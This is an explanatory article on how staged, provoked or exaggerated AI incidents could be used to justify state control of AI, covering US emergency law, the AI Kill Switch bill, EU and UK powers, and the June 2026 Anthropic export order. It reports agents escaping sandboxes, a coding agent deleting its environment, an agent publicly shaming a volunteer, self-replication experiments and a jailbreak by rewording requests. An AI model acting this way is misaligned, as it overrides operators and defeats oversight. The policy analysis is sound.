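# Staged or exaggerated AI incidents as grounds for taking control of AI

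## What counts as a staged, provoked or exaggerated AI incident

A staged or exaggerated AI incident is an event that someone presents as dangerous conduct by an AI system, although people carried it out, secretly set it up, or made it sound far worse than it was. An official who announces that an AI model has escaped and attacked the power grid will usually go on to ask for authority over the model, the company that made it, or the machines that run it. Companies can also make such claims to harm a rival or to win rules that suit them. As of December 2026, the public record seems to contain no proven case of an AI incident faked for such purposes, though it does contain real incidents, disputes about their causes, and many accusations of hype.

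Anyone judging such a claim has little time. In July 2026, members of Congress were preparing an emergency-shutdown bill two days after OpenAI admitted that a model under test had broken into another company's systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026). That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a model shut off after determining that a qualifying incident had occurred. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not respond within five days. Most of the argument over whether the claim was true would therefore take place after the model was shut off. The bill is not law, though Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves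 us from AI disaster*, saw signs after the November elections that kill switches might attract supermajorities in Congress.

### Models, agents and tests

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. The chips and data centres used to train and run models are usually called compute.

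An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes agents as typically combining a language model, which interprets the instructions and works out the steps, with a tool that executes them. An agent's operator is the person or company that sets it running.

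Developers test their models for safety, often long before release. They give the model a task inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from real systems, and watch what it does. Sometimes they switch off its safeguards first, because a model that refuses to hack anything may still be able to. The transcript is the stored record of the model's instructions, output and actions.

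"Escape" can mean different things, so anyone who hears that a model has escaped should ask whether its weights have left the developer's machines. An agent can get out of a sandbox and break into a stranger's server while its weights stay where they were, in which case the developer can still turn it off. If a model has copied its weights to computers elsewhere, the developer may not be able to. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) expect the theft or copying of weights to matter less over time, and what agents do through ordinary paid access to a model to matter more.

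The term "incident" is broader still. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has proposed a definition that governments can share. *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm, including disruption of critical infrastructure. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a hazard. This breadth suits people who collect data on accidents, but it also means that a power cut can be a genuine AI incident even if no model escaped, rebelled or decided anything.

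### One power cut, four false accounts

Suppose a city loses power for six hours one evening. The next morning, the energy minister announces that an AI model escaped from a frontier developer's laboratory and shut down the grid. The minister also asks parliament for control of the developer's data centres. The minister is the claimant, meaning the person who says that an AI incident happened and what caused it.

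The incident is *staged* if no model did anything. Contractors working for the ministry opened the circuit breakers through a remote login, say, and left a forged transcript for investigators to find. (An event that somebody simply made up would count as staged as well, though a blackout is hard to make up.)

The incident is *provoked* if a model really did open the breakers, but somebody had set it up to do so. For example, they might have given the model a working login to the control room, removed its safeguards, and told it to reach some goal whatever the consequences.

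Suppose instead that an agent that schedules repairs for the utility switched off one substation for forty minutes, and a storm caused the rest of the outage. If the minister says that a runaway model blacked out a city, the incident is *exaggerated*.

An incident is *misattributed* if, for example, a worn-out relay failed or criminals broke in for a ransom, and an AI agent that happened to be working on the same network was blamed. This can happen without anyone lying. Unlike a staged incident, which people cause in order to blame an AI system, a misattributed one happens for other reasons and is blamed on AI afterwards.

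Real claims will often combine staging, provocation and exaggeration. A provoked incident is especially likely to be exaggerated, because the claimant has to leave out how they provoked it.

Accusations of provocation need some care, since safety testers routinely provoke models as part of their work. The deceit lies in hiding the set-up or letting others forget it. In October 2026 Anthropic reported experiments with cheap consumer devices, which Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026), a partisan opinion piece hostile to AI regulation, describes in useful detail. In one, the company split a single model across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each, and the model produced text at 0.39 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per second. In another, on a closed network of eight simulated devices, researchers left a debugging port open with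 no password, and an agent found the other devices, copied files to them and started a smaller model on each. The version that spread on social media more or less combined the two experiments and left out the open port, turning them into a story about an AI that spreads itself through people's televisions. The critic of Anthropic quoted in the article works for Meta, a competitor, and the article's own verdict that today's systems are "mediocre" at best is no better supported than the scare. But on the article's account of the set-up, this was a laboratory result obtained with a port deliberately left open.

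Staging AI behaviour on a small scale is easy, and people have done it for fun. Moltbook, a social network supposedly reserved for AI agents, attracted attention in early 2026 for its posts. In *On Moltbook*, Schneier (2026) cites *MIT Technology Review*'s finding that people posing as bots had written many of the viral comments, and that even the bots' own posts were "more puppetry than autonomy". Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz obtained credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on the site. He told *Fortune* (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. The question was not urgent, however, and nobody was citing the posts as a reason to be given control of a data centre.

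### Five questions to put to any claim

The minister's announcement sounds like a single assertion. It is really five, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Did the event happen?
2. Did an AI system do it?
3. Did the system act without human direction?
4. Was the event as serious as the claimant says?
5. Does the proposed measure follow from it?

A claimant can be right that the power went out and that a model opened the breakers, but wrong about the cause, the scale or the remedy. An employee may have told the model to do it. The outage may have affected only one substation for forty minutes. Or the incident may have been possible only because the utility failed to change a password, in which case taking control of a developer's data centres would not protect the grid.

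A similar dispute has already happened, with lower stakes. In December 2025 part of Amazon's cloud service went down for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* summarises a press report that one of Amazon's own coding agents had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. Amazon replied, as quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the disruption affected a single cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) still lists the outage as an incident, on the ground that the tool malfunctioned. Bollinger and colleagues use it as their example of a system that causes disruption while working as designed.

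These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Somebody gave the agent more access than it should have had, and the agent then did something drastic with it. Amazon sells the tool, so it has a reason to stress the excess access. Someone trying to show that an AI had gone rogue would stress the agent's action and the thirteen-hour outage, and leave out that the outage affected a page where customers look up their bills.

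Whether a system acted without human direction is the hardest of these to establish, partly because direction comes in degrees. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* includes a hypothetical case in which a man asks an AI system to "generate money quickly" and it steals from a bank's customers by hacking their accounts. The man set the goal but never asked for a crime. It is defensible to call the system a rogue AI, but a stretch to say that nobody directed it.

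The victim may be unable to tell whether an incident was staged. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), on tracing agents to the people behind them, notes that the owner of an attacked system can see a record of the requests but not the deployment that sent them. A malicious operator and a well-meaning one who has lost control could leave much the same record. Inhuman speed does not settle the question either, and Bollinger and colleagues rate it as a weak sign because it is easy to mimic. Investigators can sometimes find out more. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of real-world cases, includes an agent that offered code to a software project and, when a volunteer rejected it, published a blog post shaming the volunteer. The obvious suspicion was that a person had told the agent to do this, but further investigation suggested that it was pursuing its goal by means its operator had not asked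 for.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic losses of control into those where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and those where it would be "impossible". An agent that its developer can quickly switch off belongs in neither group, however badly it has behaved. Under the Kill Switch bill, unintended conduct by a model must cause ten deaths or $100 million of damage to qualify, but interference with a lawful shutdown instruction qualifies without any damage. There is a case for this, since a model that resists shutdown is alarming before it hurts anyone, but it also makes it easier for a claimant to present a malfunction as a serious incident.

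A real and serious incident can still be used to justify a measure that doesn't address it. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, accepts that the July break-in was real and that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication. But she argues that a kill switch is meant for an over-powerful machine, while the event showed a company that had disabled its own safeguards and built a poor sandbox. She would prescribe audits, compulsory reporting and liability. Policy Gradients' *Control Failure* adds that a government review of models before public release would also have missed the event, because it happened inside the lab during testing. The kill switch bill excludes occurrences within "red-teaming or other structured testing", so lawyers could dispute whether it would have covered the incident that brought it attention. The draft is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's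 disclosure. Legislators keep drafts ready, so the date is no sign of bad faith, but it does mean the bill wasn't designed around the incident. Its sponsor nonetheless cited the hacks in August as the reason to pass it within the year, in an interview reproduced in *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

The bad inference can also favour less restraint. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book against building superintelligence, imagines a terrorist attack with an AI-designed disease, after which the AI companies demand freedom to rush ahead and build a defence.

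### What "taking control" can mean

A control measure is any official act that takes over, suspends or directs a developer, a model or compute. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* sensibly objects to calling all such measures "nationalisation", as people tend to do, because formal seizure of a company is only the most extreme of many.

Public ownership is the fullest form of state control, in which the state acquires the company, or enough of it to run it. Ackerman (2026) calls for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution, including this one, brings calls for central management in the name of safety.

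When the state compels work, the owners keep the company, but the state directs what it does by demanding priority access to its models or its staff's time. When the state seizes compute, it takes the chips rather than the company, and everyone else who was renting those chips loses access to them. In a Fortune opinion article (2026), a protester against AI development cites rogue agents as grounds to "control or eliminate" advanced AI chips worldwide.

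Suspension is a narrower measure, in which the state orders a developer to stop training, releasing or running a particular model but leaves the developer its property. The US government did something close to this in June 2026, when export controls temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Some developers want the state to have this power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested at the end of November that government should be able to block training runs and releases, according to an Axios article reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

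A declaration of emergency only activates powers that already exist in law, so it can be the most far-reaching act of all or have no effect, depending on what those powers are.

These measures differ in how easily a government can undo them once the claim turns out to be false. It can lift a suspension quickly, but returning a company after its best engineers have left is much harder. A measure's label is a poor guide here, because a state can direct a firm quite thoroughly "without changing the nameplate on the door," as The Cairo Review says of China.

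### Two ways to be wrong

Someone who acts on a false claim gives power to whoever made it. This harms the developer first, then everyone who relied on the model, and in time the public, which has given its government or a favoured company control that may outlast the story. False claims also do slower damage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses of incident reports, such as preventing repeats, judging whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. A fake report distorts all of these until someone corrects it, and its exposure makes the next honest report harder to believe.

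Dismissing a true claim can harm those who had no part in the argument, such as the company whose servers an agent has broken into or the patients in a hospital without power. The developer may even gain for a while, since it keeps selling. In September 2026 President Trump told a technology conference that fears of AI taking over were "all a hoax". Two months later, his own task force was discussing how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

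Suspicion of the claimant's motives is reasonable, but it does little to show whether an incident was staged, because a company can also profit from one that really happened. *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reported doubts about OpenAI's story within a week of the July disclosure, and *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain, 2026) relayed the charge that the big developers had hyped such scares to get rules only giants can afford. Both articles report accusations rather than established facts. Klonick thinks OpenAI turned its apology into an advertisement, but she says explicitly that she does not believe it arranged the break-in.

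Incidents can also happen without anyone reporting them at the time. OpenAI and other developers later disclosed further breakouts by their agents, often weeks or months after they happened, and IBTimes UK reported that some became public only because independent researchers had found them.

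## Which legal powers a claimed AI emergency could unlock

No American statute gives the president a general power over AI in an emergency. The available powers come from a handful of older laws, most of which Congress wrote for wars, sanctions and shortages, and each applies only after an official has made a particular finding. When someone claims that an AI incident obliges the government to take control, it matters which law they mean to use, because the law determines what they have to find, whether they must publish anything, and what they can do to the developer afterwards.

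Of the five laws that matter most, the Defense Production Act and the Export Control Reform Act apply best to an American AI company. Neither requires a public declaration, and officials can use both without publishing evidence that an incident occurred. The laws that do depend on a declaration apply rather poorly to such a company.

| Law | Who must find what | What they must publish | What it allows against a developer or data centre | How it ends | Review |
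|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president declares an emergency, which the act does not define | The proclamation, but no evidence | Nothing by itself; it activates powers in other laws | Presidential proclamation, joint resolution of Congress, or lapse after a year without renewal | Votes in Congress; courts rarely question the declaration |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | The president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" with a substantial foreign source | The declaration; reports go to Congress | Blocking deals and freezing property in which foreigners have an interest | Normally with the emergency | Courts check whether the measure fits the statute |
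| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president or a delegate judges an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | Usually nothing | Priority for government orders; allocation of materials, services and facilities; demands for information | When officials withdraw the order or the company fills it; most powers expire unless Congress renews them | Courts, which tend to defer on defence needs |
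| Communications Act, section 706 (1934) | The president proclaims a war or threat of war (for wire facilities) or a wider range of emergencies (for radio) | The proclamation, but no evidence | Closing or taking over communications facilities, with compensation | For wire facilities, at most six months after the threat of war ends | Courts; owners can sue for more compensation |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Commerce Department officials judge that an export needs a licence | Nothing, if they use a private letter | Blocking exports of software, technology or chips, including some releases to foreign staff | When officials withdraw the requirement or grant a licence | Very little |

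### What a declaration of emergency does

Under the U.S. Congress's *National Emergencies Act* (2023 text), a president who declares an emergency must immediately send the proclamation to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. According to the U.S. Code's *50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651*, emergency provisions in other statutes take effect only when the president specifically declares an emergency. The president must also name the provisions that the government will use, so anyone judging a claim can look them up and see whether any of them applies to an AI developer.

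Ending a national emergency is harder than declaring one. Under the U.S. Code's *National emergencies*, an emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice that it will continue. Congress can also end it by joint resolution, and the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes fast-track procedures that let a simple majority in each chamber force a final vote. But the president can veto the resolution, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared to build a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the override failed.

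The November 2026 elections still left Democrats without enough votes to override a veto. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, counted 256 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few undecided. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The new majority could hold hearings on a false claim and pass a resolution against it, but it would need Republican votes to end the emergency over the president's veto.

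### The sanctions law and its foreign threat

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the usual basis for American sanctions. Under the U.S. Code's *Unusual and extraordinary threat*, the Act applies only to a threat with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". A model that escapes from a laboratory in San Francisco does not obviously meet that test. It might if a foreign government had stolen the weights or foreign hackers had directed the agent, which gives anyone seeking to use the Act a reason to add a foreign culprit to their account. If they add one later, it is fair to ask whether new evidence or only legal advice prompted the change.

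The president may not need a new declaration, because President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015 and his successors kept renewing it. However, *50 USC 1701* allows the president to use these emergency powers only to deal with the declared threat. They also reach only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. That could include a data centre leased to a foreign customer, and perhaps a foreign investor's stake, but is unlikely to include a whole American company.

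Courts enforce such limits. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs. It based its ruling on the meaning of the statute and did not decide whether the emergencies behind the tariffs were real. A developer challenging a sanctions order would likewise do better to argue that the law does not cover the measure than to argue that the incident never happened.

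### Priority orders and private letters

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities among users. Its definition of "national defense" includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so it would easily cover an alleged AI attack on the power grid, as well as many events that are not attacks.

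If the energy minister from the earlier example were an American official, they could order a developer to give government engineers access to its best model ahead of paying customers, on the ground that the engineers needed it to repair the grid. A second order could require a cloud company to reserve its chips for the work. Neither order would transfer ownership to the government. Deliberately refusing to comply is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must make a stricter finding: that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without significant dislocation.

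But the act exists to get things made and delivered, so it is an awkward tool for stopping a model from running. It is also doubtful that officials could use it to make a developer retrain a model the way they want, since the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. In 2023 the Biden administration used the act more modestly, to require developers to report on their largest training runs. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Congress renews most of the act's powers for limited periods, so anyone shown an order should check that the relevant power is still in force.

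Early in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. No AI incident prompted the threat. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using the company's technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic sued, and the case was still unresolved in early June. The two measures rest on nearly opposite findings, since officials have to say that the country needs a company's services before compelling them, and that its products are a danger before barring contractors from using them.

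The government can impose export controls more quietly. Commerce officials can write a rule for everyone, or they can send a single company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect without publication, and the public may learn of it only if the company discloses it. Nvidia, for example, told its investors in August 2022 about a letter restricting its sales of AI chips to China. Officials need only judge that the export carries an unacceptable risk of reaching the wrong user or being put to the wrong use, so they don't have to show that an incident happened.

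A licence requirement may force a developer to cut off far more people than the letter covers, even though it formally leaves the company free to serve Americans. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so a developer that can't reliably separate foreign users and staff from American ones may have to block both. The act also exempts these decisions from the ordinary law under which courts review agencies, which leaves a company to argue that officials broke the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers. It is probably the best statute for a claimant who wants to act on a dubious story without defending it in public. The June 2026 block on Anthropic's new models was an export control.

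### Shutting down communications

People sometimes cite section 706 of the Communications Act as an internet kill switch. Its two main emergency powers have different triggers. The president may close radio stations or put them under government control after proclaiming a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency". The president may do the same to wire facilities, which would include the cables into a data centre, only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war.

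A blackout blamed on an AI model could plausibly count as a public peril, but that would unlock the power over radio, which is of little use against a data centre connected by fibre-optic cable. To gain power over the cables, the claimant would have to present the incident as something close to an act of war. Even then, it is unclear whether a building full of AI chips is a "facility or station for wire communication" or only a customer of one. The cables are the safer legal target, and cutting them would stop outsiders from using the model, though the chips would keep running.

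### Youngstown and the limits of seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The government argued that a stoppage would endanger troops in the field. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court rejected the seizure by six votes to three. Justice Black wrote for the Court that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Five years earlier, Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants in labour disputes.

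Even a real wartime emergency did not create a power that Congress had withheld, so the Court did not need to find that the danger was false. A developer facing seizure today could therefore win without proving that the incident was staged, which might take months.

Justice Jackson's separate opinion is now the usual guide to such cases. He thought presidential power was strongest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress. He also suspected that the framers left a general emergency power out of the Constitution because "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies", which is much the same worry that staged AI incidents raise.

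A ruling like *Youngstown* would protect an AI developer less well than it protected the steel companies. The Court ruled less than eight weeks after the seizure, which is quick for a constitutional case, and the owners got back the same mills. Officials who seized a developer's computers could copy the model's weights on the first day, and no court judgment could reliably undo that.

No statute now in force plainly authorises the president to take ownership of an AI company. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The closest power still in force is in the Military Selective Service Act. If a company refuses a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, the president may take possession of its plant and run it, without taking ownership, but must pay fair compensation.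 To use this power to get access to a model, the government would have to persuade a court that such access is an "article" or a "material". Congress could pass a new law authorising the president to take ownership, but the Fifth Amendment would require just compensation.

Taking ownership of an AI company may gain a government too little to justify the effort. A government that has priority access to a company's compute, decides which foreigners may use its models and can exclude it from defence contracts already controls much of what an owner would. It can also become a part-owner by agreement. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) lists ownership stakes in technology firms among the government's recent moves.

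### A voluntary order with an unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware reports that officials had earlier considered 90 days and that one early draft would have made the arrangement compulsory. The signed order must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) explains. It therefore gives no official the power to seize or switch off a model, even after a claimed AI emergency.

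The order matters to disputed claims about AI mainly because it relies on a classified test. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, uses the test to assess models' hacking ability and decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". If an official announced that a model had crossed the threshold, outsiders could not check. The government also helps choose which partners get early access, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the order contains no criteria for the choice.

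A White House official said that the detailed framework was complete by 1 August, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had not published it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that nobody outside could say which models it covers. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, which goes further than the text of the order. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) makes a related but more cautious point, that participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this easier to believe.

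### The bills before Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government directly order the shutdown of a model because of an incident, a power that existing statutes don't provide. It would apply to systems that were trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, are offered to outside customers, and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Read strictly, the revenue test could exclude a new model because it hasn't earned anything yet, though the Secretary of Homeland Security would revise the definitions every year.

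Covered companies would have to keep the technical means to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days. Before ordering a shutdown, the secretary, acting through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency, would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order. The company would carry out the order on its own machines, and the bill would not give officials direct access to a developer's servers, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. Violations could cost $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

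The required finding is broad. Besides deaths, large losses and resistance to shutdown, the U.S. House of Representatives text covers a model that conceals its actions from a monitoring system and any "loss-of-control scenario", which it defines as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This definition has no damage threshold. The Amazon agent that deleted its working environment might well qualify, if the model behind it were large enough. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which is a real limit, but the secretary would first decide whether it was, and a court would judge that only later.

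The draft has weaker rules on evidence. The secretary would have to report the determination to Congress, but with no deadline, and would not have to publish anything. After a shutdown, government auditors would check whether the company had obeyed the order, not whether the incident had happened. The order would have no expiry date. However, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which anyone testing the claim later would need, and it would have 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

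Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. He may be right, but the danger he goes on to describe is that companies would do no more than meet the government's minimum standard, not that an official would act on a false claim. The bill's text gives better grounds for worrying about false claims, because it defines an incident broadly and review comes late.

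On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, its sponsor, had until the new Congress began on 3 January to get it passed, because unpassed bills then expire and must be reintroduced. House Democrats had just elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, so a new version would have a well-placed sponsor. Besides the exclusion for testing, Broadband Breakfast gives another reason the bill might not cover an incident like July's. The bill applies to systems offered to outside customers, and OpenAI had not released the model involved.

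Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much broader bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban superintelligence, which it defines to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and the agency would supervise the destruction of forbidden systems. Individual offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

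Sanders cited that summer's disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta when he announced the bill in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. But the ban would depend on what a system can do, and the pause would apply without any incident, so the bill would be hard to abuse by staging an event after it becomes law. For the same reason, if lawmakers passed it because of an exaggerated event, later exposure of the exaggeration would not by itself lift the pause; Congress would have to vote again.

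On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI is "a national emergency". The speech had no legal effect, since only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*) and no vote followed. Sanders's bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. He plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers, though they will still need Republican votes to override a veto.

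The speech shows why the five questions from the previous section need separate answers. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), Sanders said that recent disruptions in air travel, banking and email, together with AI-assisted cyberattacks and breaches by rogue agents, could mark "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns". Airlines and banks can have outages that don't involve AI, and an attack in which criminals use AI is not a loss of control. Sanders was only raising a possibility, and he was asking Congress to legislate rather than claiming a power for himself. But an official who cited the same events in an emergency proclamation should tell the public which of them an AI system had caused.

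### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act grants narrower powers and sets a clearer evidence requirement. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. The Commission can order a developer to mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act does not let the Commission take over a company or its data centres.

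British law comes closer to allowing open seizure. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let ministers give regulated companies directions on national security grounds. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers a stronger power. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, they can make temporary regulations to requisition or even confiscate property, with or without compensation. A long blackout could meet the test whoever caused it, so ministers would not have to prove that an AI system was responsible. They would, however, have to show that requisitioning a data centre was an appropriate and proportionate response. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and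 after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

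## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, by private letter, that foreign nationals could not use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. Nobody claimed that either model had escaped or attacked anything, so the dispute was about a danger rather than an incident. It still resembles the minister's announcement, because officials asserted a threat, withheld their evidence and imposed controls on the same day.

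### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations that would use it to defend their own software. Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop customers from using it for hacking. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, also cites a source on Anthropic's side, who said that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

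Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) draws on interviews with people on various sides to reconstruct what followed. Amazon notified Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

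The two sides disagree about what happened on the day of the order. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without describing it. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

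The letter cited as its legal ground an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, and would last until Commerce sent another letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

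### The evidence, and who saw it

Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her account. Fable refused to check some faulty code for security problems, but repaired it when the researchers reworded the request. A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could learn something from the repairs. The researchers then turned the output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs.

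Moussouris thought this was ordinary defensive work, and she told Axios the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic chose her as the reviewer.

On the evening of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence, that the flaws in question were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In a post on 30 June, it acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could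 find the same flaws as Fable.

An interested party ran those tests, but anyone with the same code samples could repeat them, because the rival models are available to customers. About 100 security professionals also signed an open letter making much the same argument. Their support carries some weight, though few of them have likely examined the Amazon report.

The government says it also ran tests. An official told Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that it did so once it became apparent that the issue needed attention, which does not establish whether the tests came before or after the letter. The official added that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's own testing centre, had judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate. Anthropic, however, says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards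 and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". These accounts may be compatible, since strong safeguards can still have a gap that needs closing.

CAISI's results would be the natural way to settle the matter, but days after the 2 June executive order, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

### Two letters that lifted the controls

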